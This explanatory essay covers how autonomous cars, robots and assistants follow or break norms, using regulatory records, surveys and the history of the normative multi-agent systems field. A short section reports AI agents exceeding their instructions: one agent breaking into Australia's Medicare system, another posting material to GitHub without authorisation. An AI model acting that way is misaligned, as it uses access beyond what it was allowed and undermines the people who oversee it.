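Driverless cars will encounter slow cyclists far more often than they will have to make a life-or-death choice. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts about one such encounter. A driverless car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty, and no safe passing zone is in sight.

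The experts consistently put safety first, but they were flexible about the traffic rule and weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance against one another. From their answers, Suryana and colleagues derived a framework that lets the car break the law when strict obedience would undermine more important values. People accept similar behaviour from human drivers, but the interviews cannot show that the public agrees with the framework. Twelve of the experts were academics and six worked in industry, and nobody asked them to judge a human driver in the same position.

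Giving way to pedestrians raises a similar problem. At a crossing with poor visibility, a car can slow down and delay the traffic, or keep its speed and increase the risk to anyone about to step out. Suryana and colleagues note that human drivers settle such cases one at a time, by intuition, whereas a manufacturer has to settle them for every vehicle at once. People may judge a habit they forgive in one impatient driver quite differently when it is company policy.

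In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle mentions research by the roboticist AJung Moon on what a delivery robot should do when a person wants to use the same lift. The robot could wait, share the lift or go first, and the right choice might depend on whether the person is in a hurry or the parcel is urgent.

Experiments on runaway trains and crashing cars do not show, even indirectly, how close a robot may stand to someone, when it may interrupt, or what it may repeat of a conversation it heard at home. They involve dilemmas in which every option breaks some norm and people disagree about which norm matters more. With an everyday norm such as queueing, everyone knows what is expected, and the open question is how much people mind when a machine ignores it.

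### Blame, trust and cooperation

Studies disagree about how people react when a machine causes harm. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one experiment in which participants held a driverless car less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident. Participants in another judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it, and thought the victims deserved more compensation. Blame is also a poor measure of trust, since a passenger might blame the manufacturer rather than the car and still never ride in it again.

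People can distrust a machine before it has done anything wrong. Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* reports nine studies in which people generally did not want machines to make moral decisions, including decisions about driving, medicine, law and war. They objected partly because they thought machines lacked a complete mind. A good record of following norms may therefore not be enough to earn everyone's trust.

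Following norms can even put a machine at a disadvantage. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) describes experiments based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting a partner who cooperates. People cooperated less with a benevolent machine than with a human because they considered it acceptable to exploit the machine. This fits the behaviour of the children who stepped in front of the driverless bus in La Rochelle. People may expect a machine to follow norms towards them without feeling bound to follow them in return.

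### Whether the answers predict conduct

Critics of the crash dilemmas, among them Nyholm and Smids, argue that driverless cars are unlikely to face such stark choices in routine driving. Bonnefon and colleagues reply that even improbable events will happen once millions of these cars are on the road, and that the software needs some rule for them regardless. Awad and colleagues add that cars distribute risk even when nobody has to die, as when a car gives a cyclist more room by moving closer to oncoming traffic. Dignum defends the trolley problem as an abstraction of other choices, such as which victim a rescue robot should reach first.

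These replies show that manufacturers need a policy, but not that the surveys reveal which policy people would accept. The Moral Machine assumed that the car could determine with certainty who everyone was and who would die, which Awad and colleagues themselves call technologically unrealistic. Someone who would sacrifice one person to save five may not accept a slightly higher risk to one cyclist to save five drivers a minute.

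It is also unclear whether people would act as they say. The surveys on buying cars did not require anyone to spend money. *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021) found that online participants were more likely than offline participants to want to punish a robot, and that participants in the laboratory study were unwilling to blame or punish it. Most of the experiments on machines described above took place online. Answers can also be hard to reconcile within one survey. In Chen and Xie's experiment, 89 of the 1,002 participants said that diverting the train was impermissible and also that the agent should do it.

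Rahwan and colleagues, who also worked on the car surveys and the Moral Machine, accept much of this. They acknowledge that people struggle to predict their own feelings even in familiar situations, and that the results of an experiment about a future technology can't yet be checked against the real world. They recommend more immersive methods, such as virtual reality. They still defend such work because regulation is easiest before a technology has spread, when evidence about its effects is scarcest. That was a good reason to run the surveys in 2015, but it is a weaker reason to rely on them now that driverless taxis carry paying passengers and researchers can observe what people do.

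Even a perfect survey of what people expect would not establish how a car should behave. In 2017, a German ethics commission ruled out any distinction by age in unavoidable crashes. This conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data, for sparing the young, but it is not a factual mistake. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers need not follow public opinion here, but should be ready to explain their decision when a car kills a child. Visitors to the Moral Machine website also showed a weaker preference for sparing executives over homeless people. A manufacturer could learn from this what some of its customers would tolerate, but it would need a moral argument to justify building that preference into a car.

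## Cars, assistants and factory robots in use

Most of the public evidence on how autonomous agents handle norms outside the laboratory comes from driverless taxis. Waymo, which Alphabet owns, runs them in 15 US metropolitan areas (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Companies must report crashes and safety defects to the US government, so official records often include the dates and causes of their cars' breaches. Less public evidence exists on assistants and factory robots, and many of the norms that matter in their work are not laws.

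A machine may break a norm because nobody gave it the norm, because it failed to detect a situation where the norm applied, or because it had the norm and acted against it. Each cause needs a different fix. For example, adding a rule about school buses helps a car that lacks one, but not a car that cannot detect the bus.

### Rolling stops

In October 2020, Tesla released software designed to break a traffic law. Drivers must come to a complete halt at an all-way stop, but many American drivers slow to walking pace and roll through if nobody else is around. Tesla included a setting to do the same in Full Self-Driving (Beta), which steers and brakes while a person supervises.

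Tesla described its "rolling stop" feature in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). A car would cross a junction at up to 5.6 mph without stopping only if the owner had turned the feature on, the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists, visibility was sufficient, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Otherwise, the car stopped completely.

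The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), met Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss the feature. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars and disable the feature through an over-the-air software update. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries, but acknowledged that entering a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a crash.

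In this case, common driving practice conflicted with the letter of the law, and the law took precedence. Tesla's conditions for a rolling stop look much like the exception that researchers wrote for crossing a solid line, but a rolling stop saves only a few seconds. Tesla's exception was also a written policy covering tens of thousands of cars rather than one driver's lapse.

Neither the recall nor the absence of collisions shows whether the feature was safe. Tesla did not report how often its cars had used it, so there may have been no collisions because they rarely used it.

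### School buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out while children get on or off. Drivers in Texas must stop for these signals and stay stopped. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off, and down its other side. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened a federal investigation on 17 October, describes the incident.

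Other cases soon came to light. NHTSA noted in a message to Waymo that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 and had asked the company to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. In one Austin case, a car moved off while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's public schools recorded six cases, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

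Waymo's cars had a norm to stop for school buses and another not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path.

The norm about obstruction had been in the software for some time, but the behaviour appeared only with an August 2025 release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The change to prediction therefore altered how the cars followed the norm, although the norm itself stayed the same. This fits Sifakis's point that when a machine that learns to predict the world has conflicting goals or values, its predictions cannot settle what it should do.

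Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025 so that its vehicles would prioritise staying stopped for school buses. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. By then it knew of 12 police citations related to the problem and no collisions.

The violations continued after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and issues recommendations, reconstructed one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a bus was picking up students on a five-lane street in Austin. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, the worker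 answered "No", and the Waymo drove on while the stop arms were still out, followed by the car behind it.

Six vehicles passed the bus, and one of them was Waymo's. A machine that learned the local norm only from that morning's traffic could have inferred that nobody stops for school buses. The Waymo did better than the surrounding traffic until a person gave it a wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

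On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the 2025 fix was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

### Road works and a police traffic break

A similar sequence of violations, a recall and further violations occurred on freeways. In April 2026, Waymo began reviewing cases in which its cars had driven into closed lanes or onto closed ramps, and in June it recalled all 3,871 vehicles using its fifth-generation software. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026), the cars failed to recognise a construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

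Waymo paused its freeway service in May and resumed it later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police hold back the traffic behind them. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

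On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from every freeway in the state. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. It said that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions and that its cars still made over half a million trips a week on surface streets.

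### Who answers when nobody is driving

The person behind the wheel of a Tesla that rolls through a stop sign can get a ticket. In 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a driverless Waymo make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light but had nobody to ticket. California law allowed officers to cite only a licensed person for a moving violation, a DMV spokesman explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). Other states had already dealt with this, including Texas, which has treated the owner of an automated driving system as its operator under traffic law since 2017.

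Since 1 July 2026, the manufacturer has had to answer for such violations in California, because it is the party that can correct the car's behaviour. The procedure is set out in the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026):

1. An officer who observes an alleged violation may issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves it in the car with the registration papers or gives it to a company representative.
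2. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked the driving as dangerous. A company that misses the deadline may lose its permit.
3. The DMV reviews the incident. If the manufacturer can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to Jacobs, in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*.

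The restrictions can limit the size of the fleet, where it operates, how fast it drives and in what weather. They give a company reason to change the software in every car, while a ticket only gives one driver a reason to behave better.

Fines alone may not get a company to make its cars follow the rules. San Francisco issued Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, with fines totalling $957,008, according to *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026). That is about $115 a ticket, or $12,000 a week, which a company with a large fleet could treat as a cost of doing business. The tickets do not show that Waymo reasoned this way, since a car that misreads a kerb marking gets the same ticket. But a company could not treat losing access to freeways as a small running cost.

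California has also created norms that apply only to machines. Under the rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency officials can now send a manufacturer an electronic order to keep its cars out of an area. The company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. Human drivers learn that a street is closed from cones, flares and an officer's gestures, which driverless cars sometimes misread. With the electronic order, a car no longer has to work out from its surroundings that the norm applies.

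The same regulations set licensing and training standards for remote workers like the one in Michigan. If a worker's answer leads to a violation, the notice still goes to the manufacturer under the Californian procedure.

### Assistants that exceeded their instructions

Most assistants act on computers, so the norms they break usually concern access and disclosure. In September 2026, SBS News reported in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* that an OpenAI agent had broken into Australia's public health insurance system. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made this public. The relevant norm, familiar to office workers, is that being asked to do a job does not entitle you to enter systems you have no permission to use.

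OpenAI itself disclosed the other case in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published in July 2026. An agent had gone beyond its instructions and posted material to GitHub, a public website where programmers share code. This broke a norm about who may see the work. An employee who published a draft without asking would have broken the same norm, even if the draft contained nothing secret.

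An agent can exceed its instructions by violating a norm, as when it does something they forbid. It can also exceed them because a norm is missing, as when it does something that nobody thought it necessary to mention. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the instructions and a record of what the agent did, just as Waymo's engineers needed to know why a car had moved off.

It is also less clear who is responsible for what an assistant does. The ban on unauthorised access in Australia's Criminal Code applies to someone who intends to gain access and knows that it is unauthorised. That fits a hacker, but not a company whose agent did something that no employee asked for or foresaw. The EU's AI Act imposes some duties directly on companies, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. But a regulator can keep a self-driving car off certain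 roads while its maker repairs it, and that kind of restriction doesn't apply to an assistant.

### Factory robots

For decades, factories protected people from robots mainly by putting the robots behind fences. A fenced robot needs no norms, because the norms apply to people, who must cut the power before they go in. The fence is a form of regimentation, and it fails when someone has to be inside. Larry Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, found 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. Most involved a fixed robot striking a worker, and many happened during maintenance.

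In November 2023, a robot that lifted boxes of peppers at a South Korean packing plant killed a technician who was checking it. It seized him and pushed him against a conveyor belt, apparently because it could not distinguish him from a box. A rule against crushing people would not have saved him, since the robot did not detect that he was a person.

The main international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, allows people and robots to share a space under certain conditions. A robot can stand still while someone is within reach, slow down and stop as a person approaches, or move with so little force that a collision does not injure anyone. The 2025 revision added detailed requirements for shared work that ISO had previously published as a separate technical specification. It also replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because safety depends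 on the whole task, and an otherwise safe arm becomes dangerous when it holds a blade.

These methods adjust the robot to the position of a human body, but not to the informal norms of people who share a bench, such as whose turn it is to reach into the parts bin, how to hand over a tool and how fast to work at the end of a shift. A robot that freezes whenever someone leans over the bench may satisfy the standard and still be maddening to work with. A speed limit that protects a worker's hand can still allow the robot to set a pace that exhausts her.

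In a 2015 study, Allison Sauppé and Bilge Mutlu looked at three manufacturing sites that used Baxter, a two-armed robot designed to work without a fence. They found that workers related to the robot as a social being. Workers also relied on its cues to understand what it was about to do, which helped them feel safe near it. Three sites are too few to generalise from, but the study covered people at their jobs, unlike most of the survey experiments on robots.

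European law has started to cover some of this. The EU Machinery Regulation, which is due to replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to consider the psychological stress that interacting with a machine may cause. Where relevant, a machine with some autonomy must also respond to people appropriately and communicate what it is going to do and why. This comes close to turning a social norm into law, although whoever assesses the machine must decide much of what "appropriately" means.

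### Missing, unseen or overridden

The causes of these breaches are known with very different degrees of confidence:

| Case | Norm broken | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's rolling stops, 2020–2022 | Stop completely at an all-way stop | Norm known and ignored by design |
| Waymo and school buses, autumn 2025 | Stay stopped for the bus | Norm known, but ranked below not obstructing the bus |
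| Waymo in Austin, 12 January 2026 | Stay stopped for the bus | Probably failed perception, by a remote worker |
| Waymo and freeway works, April 2026 | Keep out of closed lanes | Failed perception, wrong ranking or both |
| Waymo and the traffic break, November 2026 | Stay behind the police vehicles | Unclear, possibly a missing norm |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Stay within the permission given | Unclear, either a missing norm or one ignored |
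| Korean packing plant, 2023 | Do not injure a person | Failed perception |

Tesla's engineers decided that their cars would sometimes roll through junctions. Waymo's cars passed school buses because of a mistake in how norms were ranked, and nobody at the company appears to have decided that they should. Both companies' cars had a norm against what they did, but only Tesla intended the violation. This affects how much blame each company deserves and what the repair involves. Tesla only had to switch off a feature, while Waymo had to find out how two reasonable norms had come into conflict.

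In the breaches with a well-documented cause, the harder problems were recognising the situation and deciding which norm took priority. None happened because nobody had given the machine the relevant norm, which is the failure that advocates of norm-following agents warn about. This supports the advocates' view that an agent must be able to weigh norms, but it suggests that a longer list of norms would have done little to prevent these breaches.

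However, official records are a poor guide to the norms that engineers have left out. Regulators mostly deal with breaches of laws, which engineers can look up. Engineers are most likely to leave out unwritten norms, and breaches of those go unrecorded. Police do not issue notices to a car that fails to let others merge, and no agency investigates a robot that hurries a tired colleague.

### Why incident counts are not rates

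Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025. The number rose because the cars were driving much further. Waymo's crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). A count of incidents is a poor measure of how well a machine behaves unless it is divided by exposure, meaning how often the machine had the chance to go wrong.

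Miles driven are a reasonable measure for crashes. Waymo says that its cars had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 67 million miles in Los Angeles, where it would have expected human drivers to have 11 serious-injury crashes. If that estimate is right, the chance of having none at the human rate is about *e*⁻¹¹, or 1 in 60,000. The comparison is still open to doubt, because the estimate is the company's own and, as critics point out, the cars drive only in chosen areas and mild weather. The crash counts also include events that human drivers would probably never report. Of the 186 crashes in the county so far in 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo was standing still.

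However, crash rates do not measure whether a car follows norms. None of the school bus violations behind the 2025 recall led to a collision. A car can also hit someone without breaking a rule. A Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. Waymo argues that its car braked hard, which greatly reduced the speed at which it hit the child. Crash statistics cannot settle the normative question of whether the car should already have been driving more slowly near a school.

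Measuring how often cars violate a norm requires counting the times the norm applied. Waymo's 12 school bus citations fell within 51 days, when its cars were covering about two million miles a week. That is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles, but most of those miles were nowhere near a stopped school bus. If the cars met 1,000 stopped buses in that time, the citations imply a violation rate of 1.2%. If they met 100,000, the rate is 0.012%. Both rates would be too low if the police and the cameras on the buses missed some violations. NHTSA had only one media report when it opened its investigation, but it inferred from the cars' mileage that earlier incidents were likely.

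The lack of exposure data also weakens both sides' claims about Waymo's fix. Most incidents happened after November 2025, so the fix did not eliminate the violations, but it may still have reduced their rate. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and almost a year has passed since, so most incidents would have come after the fix even if it had halved the rate. Waymo has had no citations since March, but that period includes the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses are running. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer said its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers. The five other vehicles that passed the bus in Austin make this believable, but observations from one street on one morning are not enough to estimate a rate for human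 drivers.

Very rare failures are hard to rule out even with good data. Sifakis wants autonomous systems in safety-critical work to fail no more than about once in 100 million hours. By July 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles, or five million hours at an assumed average of 20 mph. Even a perfect record over that distance could not show that the cars met his standard.

For factory robots and assistants, even basic figures on use are hard to find. Layne's 41 deaths would imply a much higher risk if maintenance workers had entered robot cells a million times than if they had done so a billion times. OpenAI's agents may have completed an enormous number of tasks without entering any system or publishing anything they should not have.

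California's new regulations require companies to report their vehicles' mileage, system failures and hard braking, which will improve crash statistics. To find out how often driverless cars pass school buses when they should stop, someone would also have to count the buses they stopped and waited for.

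## How the research community formed

Researchers began devising rules for autonomous agents long before driverless taxis were on the road. Most had software in mind, such as programs that trade in an online market. Proceedings, seminar reports and special issues record how several separate lines of work became one field, but people who took part wrote nearly all of these documents.

### Logic, social laws and norms in the mind

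The oldest line of work is deontic logic, which the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded in 1951. He modelled obligation and permission on necessity and possibility, so that people may do something if they have no obligation to refrain from it. The opening paper of AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005) recounts how logicians soon ran into paradoxes, most notoriously about what people ought to do once they have broken a rule. Computer scientists had a practical interest in the same question. In 1991, Meyer and Wieringa founded DEON, a series of workshops on deontic logic in computer science. They complained that software specifications often just ruled out illegal behaviour, which left no way to state what should happen if it occurred anyway.

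Shoham and Tennenholtz approached norms from engineering. In a 1992 conference paper and a longer 1995 article, they proposed that designers limit agents' options in advance through "social laws", much as traffic rules keep drivers out of one another's way.

Conte and Castelfranchi wanted to know what goes on inside an agent that follows a norm. In their 1995 book *Cognitive and Social Action*, they distinguished norms as constraints on behaviour, as goals and as obligations. Castelfranchi later argued that research on agents should also give the social sciences new theories and experiments. Sociologists had left room for such contributions by largely neglecting norms since the 1950s, apart from work inspired by game theory.

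These researchers would have described even a red light in different ways. Under a social law, the car does not have the option of driving through it. A deontic logician assumes the car can drive through it and asks which obligations follow. Conte and Castelfranchi would have asked how stopping became one of the driver's goals.

Boella and colleagues report that in 1999 Conte, Falcone and the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor thought legal theory and deontic logic offered a theory of how norms govern interaction, but no model that connected its social and legal concepts. In their view, agent researchers still had to explain how an agent acquires norms, how it can violate them and how it can remain autonomous.

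### Hatfield, 2005

The first symposium on normative multi-agent systems (NorMAS) was planned as a one-day event, according to its call for papers, *1st International Symposium on Normative Multiagent Systems*. It grew to two days and was held at the University of Hertfordshire in Hatfield on 12 and 13 April 2005, with 13 papers besides the introduction. The papers covered subjects as different as electronic marketplaces, international joint ventures and the role of emotion in following norms. The three chairs were Guido Boella, a computer scientist in Turin, Leendert van der Torre, a deontic logician then in Amsterdam, and Harko Verhagen of Stockholm, who used sociological theories to design agents.

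The symposium was one of ten at a convention of AISB, the British society for artificial intelligence. Kerstin Dautenhahn, who chaired the convention, wrote in its introduction about robots that increasingly share people's homes and workplaces. Robot companions had a separate symposium, so the researchers who studied norms and those who studied household robots had different programmes that week.

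The chairs' introduction called the area "emerging" and defined it only as the overlap of two existing fields. It used Jones and Carmo's definition of a normative system to describe what the chairs called a normative multi-agent system. In 2006 the chairs published a revised version at the start of a double special issue with nine papers from the symposium, replacing Jones and Carmo's definition with their own. They were also more cautious about the field's importance, changing their 2005 claim that norms "are essential" for artificial agents that collaborate with humans to "may be essential".

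The 2006 version left many questions open, including where norms come from, who enforces them and what happens when several sets of norms interact. For example, members of an online community might each have their own rules about who can use their files, and it was unclear how the community could regulate these local policies. In one paper in the issue, Davidsson and Johansson argued that the more open an artificial society is, the more it depends on the agents' owners and designers to make the agents follow norms. California's decision to hold manufacturers responsible for their driverless cars rests on much the same reasoning.

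### From legal rules to virtual worlds

The second meeting took place in March 2007 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts week-long, invitation-only computer science seminars. After four days of discussion, the participants agreed on a new definition. *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2008) reported that it covered the mechanisms by which agents represent, communicate, detect, create, modify and enforce norms. This moved the focus to what agents do with norms, from the 2006 definition's focus mainly on the norms a system contains.

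Boella and colleagues described this as a shift from a "legalistic" view to an "interactionist" one. On the legalistic view, norms come from above, and agents often follow them to avoid sanctions. On the interactionist view, norms develop from agents' interactions, and blame or exclusion is often enough to uphold them. When the seminar participants voted on which scenarios the field should tackle next, over half preferred social settings such as virtual communities and the online world Second Life, while fewer than 20% preferred electronic commerce. Boella and colleagues did not say how many people voted, so the percentages show little more than the preferences of one seminar's participants.

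Boella and colleagues used the online game EverQuest as their main example. Its publisher, Sony, had intended a monster called the Sleeper to be unkillable. Nearly 200 players from rival guilds attacked it together and had almost killed it when Sony stepped in to save it. The next day, Sony let them win. The researchers took this to show that people in a virtual world can form coalitions that the designers neither intended nor foresaw.

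They also set out ten challenges, framed as tools a programmer would need, because discussions of norms often ignored programming. One was to help agents remove norms as well as create them, since a rise in violations may mean the norm is bad, not that enforcement is too weak. Another was to give some agents the power to decide whether a new thing falls under an old concept, such as whether a digital signature counts as a handwritten one. They also wanted a player's avatar to be able to decide, while the player was offline, whether to comply with its community's norms. Assistants that act for absent users now raise a similar problem.

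Boella and colleagues described five levels of development and placed existing systems on the lowest three, where designers build norms in or agents change them under fixed rules. Research was moving to the fourth level, social reality, and the ten challenges addressed this level. At the fifth, norms would create "a new moral reality", which they considered beyond the machine ethics of the time.

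The third meeting took place in Luxembourg in July 2008, alongside the DEON conference, and the fourth at Dagstuhl in March 2009. At Dagstuhl, Savarimuthu and Cranefield proposed the first model of a norm's life cycle in AI, according to Frantz and Pigozzi's *Modelling norm dynamics in multi-agent systems*. The earliest such model in any field had come from the study of international relations. NorMAS's *Call for Papers* (2009) for the next symposium, in March 2010, invited work on newer, interactionist topics such as norm emergence and the concept of blame, as well as older topics such as formal languages and legal reasoning.

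Dagstuhl hosted further seminars in 2012, 2015 and 2018. In Schloss Dagstuhl's *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, the organisers of the 2015 seminar called it the seventh, but it was the fourth at Dagstuhl. They appear to have counted the meetings held elsewhere in 2005, 2008 and 2010, but not the one at the Lorentz Center in Leiden in 2013.

### Who came and what they wanted

The organisers of the 2012 seminar invited about forty specialists to write short papers on seven topics. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) collects the results in seven chapters by 53 authors.

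Logicians such as van der Torre and Dov Gabbay wanted a language precise enough to show what follows from a set of norms. Social simulators wanted to explain how norms arise and spread, and they ran experiments on populations of artificial agents. The volume's chapter on simulation also proposed a shared platform for such work. Software engineers cared less about the origin of norms than about getting dependable behaviour from programs that different people had written. One group at Hatfield had borrowed the idea of law enforcement for this purpose. The lawyers were mainly legal theorists, such as Sartor and Antonino Rotolo, who wanted to represent existing law with its exceptions and conflicts.

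People with such different aims had trouble agreeing on what a norm is. In the opening chapter of the 2013 volume, Balke and colleagues discussed three definitions of a normative multi-agent system and acknowledged that researchers still disagreed about which kinds of norms to use and how. They described norms as part of social reality, like money or ownership, which exist only because people jointly agree to them. In 2008, however, Boella and colleagues had allowed that a norm could be a regularity among agents whose goals happen to coincide. If all drivers avoid a flooded road to protect their engines, they behave alike without having agreed to anything, so only the 2008 account would count this as a norm.

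In the first article of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, a journal issue edited by Villata (2018), Alechina, Dastani and Logan used "norm" still more broadly. They added "rational norms" to legal, social and moral ones, and gave axioms of logic and equilibria in games as examples. By that standard, the two driverless vehicles at the narrow bridge would be following a norm even without a right-of-way rule.

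The people who set the agenda were mostly European academics. Of the 39 participants listed for the 2015 seminar, 32 worked at European institutions and 13 had written for the 2013 volume. Only one participant listed a company as an employer (IBM), as did only one of the volume's 53 authors (Deutsche Bank). No one on either list worked for a carmaker or a robot manufacturer. An invitation-only seminar in Germany will attract a higher share of European academics than the field as a whole has, but these seminars produced many of the field's definitions and research agendas.

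The themes of the 2015 seminar were social computing, governance and "agreement technologies", meaning software that negotiates on people's behalf. The organisers linked the interest in governance to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. One working group looked for "killer applications" for norms, which suggests that nobody had found an obvious one in the ten years since Hatfield. The group identified applications including audit control, cybersecurity and legal computing, but the published summary does not mention cars or robots.

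### From COIN to COINE

The field also had a series of workshops to which anyone could submit a paper. These COIN workshops (Coordination, Organizations, Institutions and Norms) began in 2006 and took place alongside large AI conferences. AAAI's *Coordination, Organization, Institutions and Norms in Agent Systems* lists papers from 2008, mostly about order among programs. Their subjects include reputation, electronic contracts, the return of favours between agents and the emergence of norms, and one paper is titled "Transgression and Atonement".

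In 2020, the organisers added "Ethics" to the name, which became COINE, and put "governance" in the full title. According to COINE, ethics had become a major interest of the workshop. The papers' topics seem to have changed more slowly than the name. Frantz (2020), in *COINE at AAMAS 2020 Workshop*, invited anyone interested in norms and ethics, but the contributions he described were about detecting norms, metrics, behavioural concepts and agent architectures. The proceedings, which also contain papers from 2017, have one section on applications and another on frameworks and architectures but none on ethics, though individual papers may still have discussed it.

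Three years later, the organisers put more emphasis on people, announcing a focus on the growing interest in norms for "social and human-centric AI" (COINE, 2023).

The workshop in Auckland on 7 May 2024 had a more traditional aim. COINE's *International Workshop on Coordination, Organizations, Institutions, Norms and Ethics* describes it as balancing the autonomy of agents, both artificial and human, with the predictability of the system. Apart from a mention of ethical agents, most of that description would have fit the 2008 workshop.

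The larger change came with the 2025 workshop in Detroit. COINE's *Call for Papers* added the aims of aligning agents with "shared human values" and making systems easier for people to understand. It also invited work on language models, and COINE's *Technical Programme* includes a keynote by Munindar Singh on norms and ethics in them. The older subjects remained, and COINE's *Papers Accepted for Presentation* for that year lists studies of tipping points and emerging conventions, both close to topics from 2008. The *Papers Accepted for Presentation* for 2026 include work on privacy, transparency and contracts for AI agents. Another paper argues that ethical frameworks designed for single actions fail for systems that act in long sequences.

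### When the motive changed

The dated texts only partly support the view that the field began by studying order among software agents and later turned to machines among people. The organisers of the 2013 meeting in Leiden wrote one of these texts, the Lorentz Center's *Description & Aim*, to explain the meeting's purpose.

| Year | Text | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Shoham and Tennenholtz's paper | Reduce conflicts between agents and promote cooperation |
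| 2005 | Preface to the Hatfield symposium | Build agents that show humanlike intelligence or collaborate with humans |
| 2008 | Editorial on the 2007 Dagstuhl seminar | Help communities in virtual worlds to make and manage norms |
| 2013 | Description of the Leiden meeting | Control and coordinate agents so that the system meets its objectives |
| 2015 | Description of the Dagstuhl seminar | Connect norms with social computing, governance and negotiation |
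| 2023 | Invitation to COINE | Respond to interest in human-centric AI |
| 2024 | Aims of COINE in Auckland | Balance the agents' autonomy against predictability |
| 2025 | Call for papers for COINE | Make systems more effective, align agents with human values and earn people's trust |

People were part of the motive in 2005, when the symposium's topics included "mixing artificial and human agents in hybrid social systems". In 2013, the organisers in Leiden wrote mainly about controlling agents, so the focus did not move steadily from software to people. A change in the standard of success became visible between 2020 and 2025. In earlier texts, success mostly meant that the system worked, while in the 2025 call it also meant that the system's behaviour fitted human values. The Auckland text shows that this change was uneven.

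Self-driving cars and ethics had appeared earlier, but as minor topics. The 2013 volume covered autonomous vehicles as one of about ten applications, alongside wireless grids and educational games. The 2018 journal issue contained an article on ethics and design, but its case study was Nike's code of conduct, which has little to do with how a machine behaves among people.

Organisers also reuse old text, so an idea's first appearance is better evidence than later repetitions. The description of the 2015 seminar repeats several sentences from the 2005 preface almost word for word, including the claim that these systems offer "a promising model for human and artificial agent coordination".

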